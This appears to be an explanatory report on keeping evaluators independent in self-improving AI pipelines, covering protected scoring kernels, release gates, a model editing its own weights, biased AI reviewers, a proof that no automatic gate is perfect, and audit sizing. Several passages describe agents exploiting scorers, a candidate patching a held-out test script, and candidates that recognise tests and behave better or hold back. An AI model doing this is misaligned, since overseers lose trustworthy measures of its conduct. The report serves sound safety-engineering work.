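This does not show that hiding the private score made the agents more honest. Testing that would require a second loop that selected on the public score, which the researchers did not run. They also cannot say which of the accepted rewrites caused the fall. One rewrite added a standing reminder that hidden data would decide the score and that robust solutions were preferable. Others changed the search strategy and shortened the prompts, which may have helped the agent write better kernels. A rule against picking lucky high scores never changed the agent's choice when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, so it probably does not explain the fall. The measure also counts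 honest kernels that happen to work badly in training, so some of the fall may reflect better engineering rather than less exploitation.

The final version had also changed part of its own test. One task's held-out scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the agent added a small patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. The repair seems sensible, but a candidate's code still altered how a held-out test ran. If the patch turned crashes into partial marks, some of the rise in the grade may have come from the scoring rather than from better research. Strict isolation would have kept the patch out until a person had reviewed it.

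### A protected kernel and an editable part

In The Infinity Machine, Ganesan divides the system into a "kernel" that the agents cannot write to and a "genome" that they can propose to change. The kernel, which is unrelated to GPU kernels, contains the scorers, the private data, the archive of past versions, the budget controls and the gate. The genome contains prompts, tools, reusable skills, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the instructions of the "meta agent", which proposes the changes. A component belongs in the genome if an agent may legitimately want to change it, and in the kernel if changing it would let the agent alter its own grade.

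Agents work in fresh containers that hold no kernel code, private data or passwords, and network access is off by default. The kernel keeps its own record of tool calls and scores each solution in a separate container. On some tasks the private test adds little secrecy, because the solution is a mathematical object that a program can check exactly. On these tasks the kernel reruns the same public check itself, which protects against a false report of the result but not a mistake in the check.

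A proposed change to the genome has to meet several conditions:

- It touches at most 12 files, all in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the byte.
- Performance falls by no more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, on either the tasks the meta agent knows or the held-out ones.
- The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent.
- If the gain exceeds 0.3, the change waits for a person to review it.

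The last condition treats an unusually good result as a warning sign, but it would still miss the 20-point inflaters in the nightly example because their gain of 0.2 is below the limit. The performance condition prevents a large loss from any single change but does not require a gain, so ten successive changes could each lose 0.02 and together lose 0.2. Cost can drift in the same way. Five accepted changes in a row that each raise it by half would make the system cost about 7.6 times as much. Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well as with the incumbent would expose both kinds of drift.

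These thresholds have had little testing. The system has submitted one self-written update, a playbook, to the gate, which rejected it for exceeding the cost limit. No self-written change has passed, so all of the system's research results came from the original genome and from changes that Ganesan made by hand.

### Stricter rules automatically, looser rules only with a person

A developer can also let the pipeline make some changes alone and reserve the dangerous ones for people. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies this idea to the policy that decides which actions an agent may take. The system can tighten its policy by itself, but a person must approve any change that loosens it. In one demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. More actions would now trigger a notice, so the change counted as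 stricter and took effect automatically.

The proposer can write only policy rules, so it cannot propose changes to the tests or to the code that approves proposals. Separate code decides whether a change is stricter or looser, regardless of how the proposer labels it. The proposer must also predict the effect of its change on recorded cases, and the pipeline closes the proposal if the measured effect differs from the prediction.

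The rule limits what a faulty or compromised proposer can do unattended. It does not stop a system from becoming useless, since the strictest possible policy blocks every action. Soni reduces this risk by testing each proposal before adoption. A harder limitation is that the rule only works for changes that a program can rank as stricter or looser, such as a change to a threshold. Nobody can say in advance whether a new skill or a new set of weights is "stricter". For changes to the system's abilities, Soni therefore uses another gate, which requires a verified gain in correct answers, forbids edits to the acceptance criteria and ignores the model's reported confidence.

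Part of the evidence for all this comes from model checking, in which a program goes through every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and checks whether a rule holds in each. The checker covered 291 states for the most important rule, that no action happens without a valid single-use permission, and 72 possible inputs for the gate on new abilities. Soni also gave the checker deliberately broken models, and it found the fault in every one, so it can at least detect the violations that Soni thought of.

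These results are proofs about small models of the logic and do not cover the learned parts of the system, such as the component that estimates risk. A gate can correctly refuse every candidate marked "unverified" and still accept a bad one that the verifier mislabeled. The tightening rule has weaker support than the paper's summary table suggests. The table lists it with the properties that hold over all 291 states, but Soni's description of that check covers only three properties: the need for a permission, its single use, and a supervisor's power to stop an agent at once.

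The rest are ordinary tests that Soni, the sole author, ran on Soni's own system. They include a suite of 563 software tests and an experiment in which none of 432 planted instructions triggered a real action. In one run on a small model, the gate for new abilities helped raise accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. It also rejected one candidate that only inflated the model's confidence and another that lowered accuracy. Soni calls self-grading the fundamental limitation of these results. Soni had planned a challenge for outside attackers but had not yet completed it.

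### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the generator and the candidate are the same model. The team, led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. The model wrote code that changed some of the weights directly, without the usual training. It could run itself up to 20 times in a session to test its edits, and then submitted one or withdrew. The preprint appeared on 16 November 2026, and ten days later The Rio Times had found no independent replication (*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026).

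The researchers used two protocols. In the first, the model decided alone whether to submit its edit. In the second, outside software first compared the edited model with the original on 256 reserved problems that the session could not read, and the model saw the result before deciding. They tested each submitted edit on 490 further problems, of which the original model solved 57.2%. All changes below are in percentage points, with the standard error of the outside check in brackets.

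| Session | Outside check | Decision | Change on the 490 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First protocol | none | submit | +1.1 |
| Second protocol, session 1 | +2.5 (1.2) | submit | +0.5, not significant |
| Second protocol, session 2 | +6.6 (1.5) | submit | +4.0 |
| Second protocol, sessions 3, 4 and 7 | no edit left to check | withdraw | not tested |
| Second protocol, sessions 5 and 6 | +0.2 (1.2) each | withdraw | not tested |
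| Second protocol, session 8 | +2.5 (1.2) | submit | +6.6 |

The two largest gains came from sessions with an outside check, but this is not a controlled comparison. Under the second protocol, the model could also test up to four edits side by side, was instructed to test the parts of an edit separately, worked in a sealed-off workspace and had half an hour more. The table also compares eight sessions with one, and the best of eight will usually beat a single attempt. The first protocol's only other session on the undamaged 27B model used a longer limit on answers, and the model withdrew its edit.

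The check came too late in each session to help the model find a better edit, so it could affect only the final decision. It preceded a withdrawal in just two sessions. The researchers did not test withdrawn edits on the 490 problems, so nobody knows whether those two withdrawals helped or hurt performance. A controlled study would compare decisions on the same finished edits with and without the check.

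The check was also a rough guide. Sessions 1 and 8 both scored +2.5, but one edit gained 0.5 points on the larger test and the other gained 6.6. Chance may explain part of the difference. The check cut answers off at a quarter of the length the final test allowed, so it measured something slightly different. It was also advisory rather than a gate in the sense of the sixth step, because the model that wrote the edit still made the decision.

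The smaller, 9-billion-parameter model in the same study is a better argument for an independent gate. Under the first protocol, it submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already failed, so the test could not show a loss of accuracy. An evaluator with a few dozen ordinary problems would have detected the loss, and separate code with the power to reject the edit would have blocked it.

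In another experiment under the first protocol, the 27B model repaired a damaged copy of itself and was not supposed to have access to the undamaged weights. Fan and colleagues report that none of the model's code opened those files, but the system would not have blocked it. The second protocol used a sealed workspace to prevent such access instead of checking afterwards what the model had done.

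### What the separation costs

Limited feedback makes the generator's work harder. If the evaluator runs 500 held-out tasks and returns only "accepted" or "rejected", each candidate yields at most one bit of information about those tasks, compared with about nine bits for a total score and up to 500 for a full list of passes and failures. The full list would help an automatic generator repair a coding agent, just as it would help an engineer. Developers can partly compensate by giving full details on public tasks and only brief results on held-out ones, which is close to what AIDE² does for its candidates.

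None of these studies measured how much limited feedback slows a search, but two of the Illinois sessions offer a hint. In its first session on its own weights, the 27B model had long, slow test runs, completed five comparisons and withdrew. In the next, with shorter answers, it completed 15 and found the edit that gained 1.1 points. This is weak evidence, but a generator that learns less from each round will probably need more rounds.

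Private test data also become less private with use. In AIDE², the generator can learn from private test cases without seeing them, because each grade reveals something about what scores well on them. The grade therefore becomes weaker evidence as the run goes on, and the four external benchmarks become more important. Soni addresses this problem by forbidding the gate to adopt a change based on old tests alone, so someone has to supply new ones. Good test cases are expensive, especially for long tasks, and a pipeline that runs every night will use them up faster than an annual evaluation would.

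People also have to maintain everything that the pipeline may not change. For most of his experiments, Ganesan chose the problems, wrote the verifiers and task notes, fixed kernel bugs and updated the notes after each session with lessons for the next. Three times he wrote new search strategies by hand, which counts as a kernel change under his own rules. He judges that such changes were decisive for several results. Two of his verifiers stayed exploitable for a full iteration before he repaired them, and the agents could not repair them.

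The crashing script in AIDE² poses the same difficulty. A candidate noticed a real fault in the evaluation, and a strict boundary would have left the fault in place until a person found it. Developers can keep the boundary but let agents report suspected faults to the evaluator's owner, who decides whether to change the scorer. After a repair, the evaluator also has to rescore the incumbent, or it will compare the next night's candidates with a score from a different test.

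## Why a separate evaluator can still be wrong

Isolating the scorer stops a candidate from changing it, but the scorer can still misjudge the candidate. A developer can use containers and permissions to secure independence of access, meaning that the candidate cannot reach the scorer, its data or its records. The scorer also needs independence of error, meaning that it doesn't tend to overlook the same faults the generator tends to introduce. Permissions can't secure this, because two language models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes even when they are isolated from each other.

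### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose two checkers each review 1,000 faulty candidates and miss 10% of them, and the gate rejects a candidate if either checker flags it. The first checker misses 100. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those 100, and 10 faulty candidates (1%) pass. If it misses exactly the same candidates, all 100 (10%) pass, as they would with the first checker alone.

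Real pairs usually fall somewhere between. If both checkers have the miss rate $m$ and their misses have the correlation $\rho$, the share of faults that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of bad candidates ($m = 0.1$) and the correlation $\rho$ between their misses is only 0.3, 3.7% of bad candidates get past both, nearly four times the 1% that would get past independent checkers. A developer who multiplies the two error rates to estimate the combined rate is assuming that $\rho$ is zero.

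Measuring the correlation between checkers' errors requires a set of known faults and a record of which checkers missed each one. A combined figure is not enough. Zhou's three-judge panel passed 55% of wrong answers, but three independent judges that each accepted 82% would together pass the same share. Zhou's self-judged training also made other companies' judges more lenient, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

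Chen and colleagues describe how an evaluator can be wrong when it shares weights with the generator. They cite an analysis by Tan and colleagues of models that reward themselves according to their own confidence. Such a model gives too much reward to the mistakes it is most sure of, so training reinforces them even if nobody attacks the scorer.

Using a different model as the evaluator helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Chen and colleagues also report on SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had scored the soundness of each submission. Twelve frontier models showed a pervasive bias towards optimism, so swapping one for another would probably not have removed the bias.

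A proof checker or a program that runs the code is more likely than another language model to fail for different reasons from the model being checked. Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers as the most reliable signals, followed by running the code, then learned judges, and a model's own confidence last. They present the ranking as a pattern they saw across the literature, not a measured law. One experiment they cite suggests that even a little outside checking can help a lot. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round made it rise again.

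### Judges that favour machine-written work

The early work that made model judges popular found that they agreed with people about 80% of the time, according to Chen and colleagues, but also that they favoured long answers and their own output. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) measured how AI reviewers treat machine-written research papers in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. The reviewers all ran on GPT-5.5, with different instructions and code. They judged 100 human-written papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted, and 100 papers from each of three AI writers.

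| Reviewer | Accuracy on human-written papers | Accepted human-written papers | Accepted AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt from Sakana AI | 63% | 13% | 1–5% |
| Published HyperAgents reviewer | 73% | 25% | 12–43% |
| Reviewer evolved in the comparison run | 88% | 45% | 64–86% |

The reviewer that was most accurate on human-written papers also favored machine-written papers the most, accepting them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues call this self-preference, but no human judged the AI papers, so some of the gap could reflect the papers' quality. The Sakana reviewer used the same model but favored human-written papers, so instructions matter as well as weights. Accuracy on human work did not predict how a reviewer would treat machine work. This is a problem for a developer choosing an evaluator, because a gate in a self-modifying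 pipeline scores mostly machine work.

### Candidates that recognise a test

A candidate may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Held-out data doesn't prevent this, because the candidate may recognise the kind of situation even if the tasks are new to it. Cues could include a code repository with no history, an invented company name or a machine with no network connection. The missing network connection is also part of the isolation that protects the scorer.

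Suppose a candidate skips a required permission check in 10% of ordinary jobs. It recognises four out of five test tasks as tests and follows the rule on those, so its measured violation rate is 2%. The incumbent skips the check in 5% of jobs and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 5%. The candidate therefore scores better at the gate, even though it breaks the rule twice as often in ordinary jobs. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not correct the error, because the measured rate would stay near 2%. Selection will favour candidates that recognise tests, just as it favours those that benefit from any other bias in the score.

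A candidate that recognises a test can inflate its score for conduct more easily than its score for ability. It can choose to follow a rule just for the test, but recognising a maths test does not supply the answers, so it can raise the score only if the candidate tries harder than it would in ordinary work. A candidate could also hold back deliberately, but a gate that promotes high-scoring candidates would reject it. Holding back helps a candidate only where a developer uses the test to decide whether a system is too dangerous to release.

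An evaluator can check whether a candidate behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same tasks with and without the suspected cues, or by comparing its behaviour in the test and in live use. A difference exposes the problem. Equal rates of misbehaviour are weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the candidate may recognise both versions as tests. For this reason, METR would not be reassured by a sudden fall in observed misbehaviour. Models can act on the knowledge that they are being scored, as the OpenAI agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

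### The case for changing the evaluator

If the scorer has faults, improving it along with the agents seems natural. A fixed test also leaves little room to measure improvement once scores are high. If an incumbent passes 495 of 500 tasks, even a much better successor can gain at most one percentage point. In an article about their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues compare a loop with a fixed test to a student who studies for one exam and stops after acing it. In one of their experiments, the reviewer never changed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the AI writer's validation papers, so its decisions could no longer distinguish a good writer from a better one.

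An evaluator whose standard changes can drift along with the agents it judges, so that scores rise but the papers don't improve. Iacob and colleagues accept this objection and argue that an evaluator may change only at set times, and only after a comparison with fixed examples whose answers people already know.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is named after the biological hypothesis that species evolve against competitors that are also evolving. It builds on the Huxley Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine that rates a version by the performance of all its descendants as well as its own score. Each version in the archive is a workspace containing an agent for the task (such as a coder), an evaluator (such as a code reviewer) and a meta-agent that edits the whole workspace. The generator may therefore rewrite evaluators, but not the code that runs the scoring.

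The search runs in stretches called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent, so all the scores mean the same thing. New evaluators that the meta-agent has written meanwhile take a test of their own on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate on the anchor takes over, and a tie keeps the old one. With $S$ correct verdicts and $F$ wrong ones, the cautious estimate is

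$$\text{the 5th percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

which is a low guess at the evaluator's true accuracy. An evaluator with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.64, and one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73. The second wins despite its lower raw accuracy because there is more evidence for it.

When the system replaces its evaluator, it erases every score that depended on the old one. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed. Erasing scores costs money because the new evaluator has to grade old work again, so the system doubles the interval between possible replacements. This keeps the number of regradings below twice the total number of evaluations.

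Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every estimate of accuracy on the anchor is within $\eta$ of the truth, a replacement's accuracy on the anchor can be at most $2\eta$ lower than its predecessor's. The guarantee does not cover accuracy on the work that the agents will produce later.

### What the Red Queen Gödel Machine achieved

The headline result is on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Both the Red Queen search and a comparison search used the benchmark's own tests, and the Red Queen search added an evolving code reviewer. Its best coder passed 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks and the comparison coder passed 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks (23 against 21) from one search of each kind. On Polyglot, a larger set of 166 programming tasks, the Red Queen coder led by three tasks (71.7% to 69.9%), though its search used fewer tokens.

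The reviewer's own record makes it harder to credit the DeepSWE gain to better evaluation. The system replaced the code reviewer 11 times. Every reviewer before the last accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues concede that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The winning coder appeared after only the third replacement. The final reviewer distinguished roughly between patches, accepting 21% of failing ones and 35% of passing ones, but it still rejected nearly two thirds of the correct work. An evaluator can therefore be selected for its performance on the anchor and still be little use for judging what the candidates write.

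The larger gains came on tasks without an automatic test. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the Red Queen writer's papers and 21.8% of the comparison writer's, at about the same search cost. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, but the writer also led with the other three. The lead was smaller in proof writing, where the best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a human-designed system averaged 4.07. It disappeared when the grader that had evolved alongside the prover was excluded, leaving the prover at 4.03 and the human-designed system at 4.08. That grader had scored the prover's proofs more generously than the two independent graders did, which is the kind of drift the objection predicts, although the sample is only 20 problems. No human experts scored the papers or the proofs.

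Controlled comparisons on cheaper models support the same conclusion but don't establish it. In paper reviewing, the full method reached 95% accuracy on the anchor, compared with 78% for a reviewer that never changed. In proof grading, the full method agreed with human grades 67.3% of the time. A version that let the grader's code evolve but never changed the evaluator guiding the search agreed 65.7% of the time, a difference well within the uncertainty.

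Iacob and colleagues also corrected the preference for machine-written papers at the end of an epoch. They collected the AI papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. Half of the new score came from accuracy on good human papers, a quarter from accuracy on bad ones and a quarter from rejecting the AI papers. A reviewer that rejected everything would therefore score only 0.5. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of those by the Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

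Similar acceptance rates don't show that the reviewer is equally strict with both groups. Showing this would require knowing how good the AI papers were, but the method assumes that the AI papers the old reviewer accepted deserved rejection. The same reviewer also accepted only 10% of the comparison writer's papers.

This design depends mostly on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that the anchor limits how good they can become. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to work with far fewer known answers. It builds a scoring rule from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. It selects combinations that agree with ten reference items, takes account of consensus on unlabelled outputs, and audits the result against a second anchor that the search never reads. People can inspect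 the finished rule, which is an advantage over a model judge.

Ten items are too few to show that a scoring rule is reliable. A rule that is wrong a quarter of the time has a 5.6% chance of getting all ten right, so a search through 100 such rules would turn up five or six that look perfect. *Who Grades the Grader?* includes an audit for the same reason that a gate needs held-out data: selecting among evaluators, like selecting among candidates, favours those that scored well by chance.

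### The score that pointed the wrong way

An evaluator can have a fault that none of its checks detect. Ganesan ran the Infinity Machine three times in a mode where agents choose the research problem and write the scorer. Four checks replaced human approval. The kernel ran the scorer on cases with known answers, a second agent tried to build invalid solutions that the scorer would accept, and the kernel replayed those attempts. Finally, an agent that had never seen the scorer wrote its own checker and tested the best solution.

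In the second run, the agent chose to look for a smaller sorting network. This is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order, and the fewer comparisons it needs, the better. The record for 31 inputs was 180. The kernel gives a score of 1 at the first end of a stated range and 0 at the second. The agent wrote the range as 186 to 175 when it meant 175 to 186, so worse networks scored higher:

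| Comparisons in the network | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (worse than the record) | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (would beat the record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The scorer passed all four checks. It counted comparisons correctly and rejected all 23 of the second agent's invalid networks. The second agent assumed that the range worked as intended and reported 0.545 for the record. A later agent, writing the final report, noticed that this did not match the actual 0.455 but did not work out why. The independent checker correctly confirmed that the best network was valid and had 180 comparisons.

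The mistake did not change the outcome because the search found no valid network smaller than 180. If it had found one, the system would have ranked it as worse. The report covers only the highest-scoring solution, so the new record would have stayed in the archive unreported.

These checks were useful in other ways. In the first run, the second agent prevented a false claim by discovering that the record the system was trying to beat was out of date. But the checks only tested whether the scorer recognised valid solutions, not whether it ranked them correctly, so a fifth agent looking for invalid networks would not have caught this fault. Ganesan proposes checking that a known better solution gets a higher score, and here the networks with 186 and 180 comparisons would have been enough to reveal the fault. He had reversed a range himself in an earlier task on chip design and caught the mistake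 before any agent ran.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Better checks reduce such errors, but there is a limit to what they can guarantee. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no fully automatic gate can be right about every possible candidate. A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. The proof that no gate can be both rests on these premises:

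1. The gate is a program that always finishes and answers yes or no.
2. It has to be right about every pair of incumbent and candidate, including pairs that nobody would normally write.
3. A candidate can be any program. It may run for any length of time, and it may contain the gate's code and run it on itself.
4. The true score depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and at least one program scores higher than another.

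The proof uses a simplified true score, which is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent outputs 0. The candidate runs the gate on the incumbent and itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts the candidate, it has accepted a program no better than the incumbent, and if it rejects the candidate, it has turned down a real improvement. Since every gate must either accept or reject, every gate is wrong about some candidate.

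Giving the gate an easier task doesn't remove the problem. Moser and colleagues consider a search program that can read the generator's code and only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one. It also fails, because the generator can propose a candidate whose behaviour depends on the search program's choice. The mathematics is classical, as they acknowledge, and the result about single candidates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. Their contribution is to apply this mathematics to pipelines with gates. They have also published a version of the main proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

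The result covers test suites, reward models, AI reviewers and any fixed combination of them, since several programs working together are equivalent to one larger program. It also covers gates that use randomness. If such a gate were right at least two thirds of the time on every pair, a program could run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. That program would be the perfect gate that the proof rules out. The result also covers gates with memory, because in each memory state the gate acts as a fixed gate and misjudges some candidate. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of this kind. Human judgement might therefore help, but the theorem does not show that it is reliable.

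### Hiding the gate, accepting incompleteness, or setting limits

Hiding the gate's code and decisions makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, so the guarantee remains false. Moser and colleagues describe secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker. Secrecy also weakens over time, because a generator that sees only "accepted" or "rejected" can gradually learn to predict the answer. Moser and colleagues' construction fails if the generator gets no feedback from the gate and has no way to model it, but a pipeline whose generator learns from earlier rounds doesn't meet that condition. Even if the condition is met, blocking this one construction doesn't prove that a perfect gate exists.

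The theorem does not rule out a sound gate that misses some improvements. A gate that rejects everything is sound, though useless. A better gate accepts a candidate only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a trusted program can check, as in Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine of 2003. Such a gate still misses infinitely many real improvements because they have no proof in the chosen system. It also needs an exact mathematical definition of "better", which nobody has for a customer-service agent.

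Most working pipelines avoid the problem differently, by using a limited score. If each test has a time limit and the generator may propose only a fixed number of candidates, a gate can run every candidate and compare the results, which makes it sound and complete for the limited score. The troublesome candidate can no longer defeat the gate, because it would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, which is too short. The nightly loop with its 500 tasks uses a limited score, so the theorem gives no reason to think that its gate will miscount passes.

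What remains is the difference between the limited score and the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that all pass such a gate while the system gets worse. Take ten tasks and an incumbent that solves all of them correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Round | Correct within the limit (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
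|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score rises and the true score falls in every round, although no candidate manipulates the evaluation or has any information about the gate. The example is constructed, so it shows that this can happen, not how often it does. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for everyday rounds and occasionally rerunning the evaluation with a longer one, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the loss could grow if the generator learned when the longer tests were due.

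## Limiting how many candidates are tried

Even if a gate counts every pass correctly, it can promote a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, because a score on 500 tasks depends partly on luck. The more candidates a pipeline tries, the more luck tends to inflate the winner's score. Isolating the scorer does not prevent this, because it happens without any tampering. A candidate quota reduces the effect by limiting how many candidates can get a lucky score.

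### How luck grows with the number of tries

In the nightly loop, the standard error of a score on 500 tasks is about 2.2 percentage points. Suppose that every candidate has the incumbent's true pass rate of 60% and that their errors are independent. The best of $N$ candidates is then expected to score

$$60 + 2.2\,\kappa_N$$

where $\kappa_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

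| Candidates tried | $\kappa_N$ | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 67.1% |

A winning score of 66% is close to what the best of a hundred worthless edits would get by chance. The chance that at least one of them passes at least 330 of the 500 tasks is about 30%. The false gain from picking the best candidate grows slowly with batch size, so cutting the batch from 1,000 candidates to 100 removes only 1.6 points of it. Testing on 5,000 tasks instead of 500 removes more than two thirds of it at any batch size.

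Assuming independent errors is pessimistic here, because all the candidates are tested on the same 500 tasks. If the tasks are easy, every candidate scores higher, as does the incumbent if it is tested on them too, so this luck doesn't favour one candidate over another. Small edits of the same program will also pass and fail mostly the same tasks. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the winner's expected lead over the incumbent is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.75$, the best of 100 candidates leads by about 2.8 points instead of 5.5.

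Some differences between candidates are usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured gains and $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from real differences. On a fresh set of tasks, the winner's measured gain exceeds its real gain by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

Suppose the average candidate is as good as the incumbent, real gains have a standard deviation of 1 point, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The best of 100 candidates will show a gain of about 6 points, of which only 1 is real. Promoting it is still correct, but if the gate also records its 66% as the score to beat, an equally good edit the next night will look like a failure. Rescoring the incumbent on each night's tasks avoids this.

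Accepting only candidates that appear to improve on the incumbent also biases the accepted scores upward. A single candidate that is actually 2.2 points worse will look like an improvement about 16% of the time if the score's standard error is also 2.2 points. When it does, its score is too high by 3.4 points on average, so it appears to be about 1.2 points better than the incumbent.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this happens in a small loop. A language model proposed edits to the prompt of an agent running on a small Qwen2.5 model. The gate tested each edit on the same 40 maths problems and kept it if the score rose. The agents' answers varied randomly from run to run, and no large improvement was available. The gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them showed no gain on 120 fresh problems. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The strongest lost none,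 although every edit accepted for it was a false improvement, so much of the damage was pointless change rather than lost accuracy. These averages come from three runs by a single author. Also, 120 problems are too few to detect very small gains, so some of the "false" edits may have helped slightly.

### How large an audit has to be

An audit tests a frozen candidate on tasks that nobody used to write or choose it. For each task, let $d$ be +1 if the candidate passes and the incumbent fails, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if they get the same result. The measured gain is the average of $d$ over $n$ tasks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities with a limited range, covers the chance that a candidate with no real gain reaches a threshold $t$:

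$$P(\bar d \ge t) \le e^{-nt^2/2}$$

With $N$ candidates, the chance that at least one of them does so is at most the sum of the separate chances, $N e^{-nt^2/2}$. This step, called a union bound, holds even if the candidates' errors are correlated. Setting the sum equal to an acceptable risk $\alpha$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\ln(N/\alpha)}{t^2}$$

With a risk of 5% ($\alpha = 0.05$) and a threshold of five percentage points ($t = 0.05$), auditing all 100 candidates requires about 6,100 tasks per candidate. The developer can instead screen all 100 on the usual 500 tasks, freeze the best five and audit only those, on about 3,700 tasks each.

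| Plan | Audit tasks per candidate | Candidate runs, including screening |
|---|---|---|
| Audit all 100 | 6,081 | 608,100 |
| Screen 100, audit 5 | 3,685 | 68,425 |

The saving comes almost entirely from auditing fewer candidates. The five finalists can share one set of audit tasks if the developer freezes all five finalists before anyone sees a result. The formula does not include the number of candidates screened, because a lucky score in screening does not help a candidate on fresh tasks.

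With 500 tasks and 100 candidates, the same guarantee would require a threshold of about 17 points, far above any gain the nightly loop is likely to produce. But Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. If the candidate and the incumbent each pass 60% of tasks, independently of each other, a normal approximation reduces the number of tasks required from 6,100 to about 2,100.

The formula limits false acceptances but does not guarantee that good candidates pass. A candidate with a real gain of five points will miss a five-point threshold about half the time. Halving the threshold would let most such candidates through but would quadruple the number of tasks needed.

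### Why reusing the test breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that each candidate was fixed before anyone drew the tasks. This assumption fails if the generator uses last night's results to write tonight's candidate and the tasks stay the same. Edits that happen to suit those tasks survive, later edits build on them, and the system gradually overfits to the test.

Reusing the same audit tasks requires a larger audit when the feedback could lead to more candidates. Suppose a generator submits one candidate a night for 100 nights, is tested on the same tasks each time, and is told only "accepted" or "rejected". Each answer can lead to a different next candidate, so there are two possible candidates for the second night, four for the third and about $2^{100}$ over the whole period. The union bound has to cover them all because nobody knows in advance which ones the generator will write.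 Replacing $N$ with $2^{100}$ raises the audit from 6,100 tasks to about 58,000.

That is still far fewer than the 608,100 different tasks needed to give each of the hundred candidates a fresh set. Reusing tasks can therefore reduce the total needed if the test is large enough and returns little enough feedback. The total falls further when few candidates are accepted. If the loop has to stop after its fifth promotion, only about 79 million candidates are possible, and 17,000 tasks are enough. Returning total scores instead of a yes or no increases the number of tasks needed, because each score can lead the generator to many more possible candidates.

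Two methods from 2015 limit what feedback reveals about held-out data. One is the reusable holdout by Dwork and colleagues, which Lonkar cites as a form of controlled information release. The analyst can study a public data set freely. When the analyst asks how a model performs on the held-out data, the system compares its scores on the two sets. If they are close, the system returns the public score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts the query toward a limit. The held-out data therefore lose their value mainly when a query reveals overfitting.

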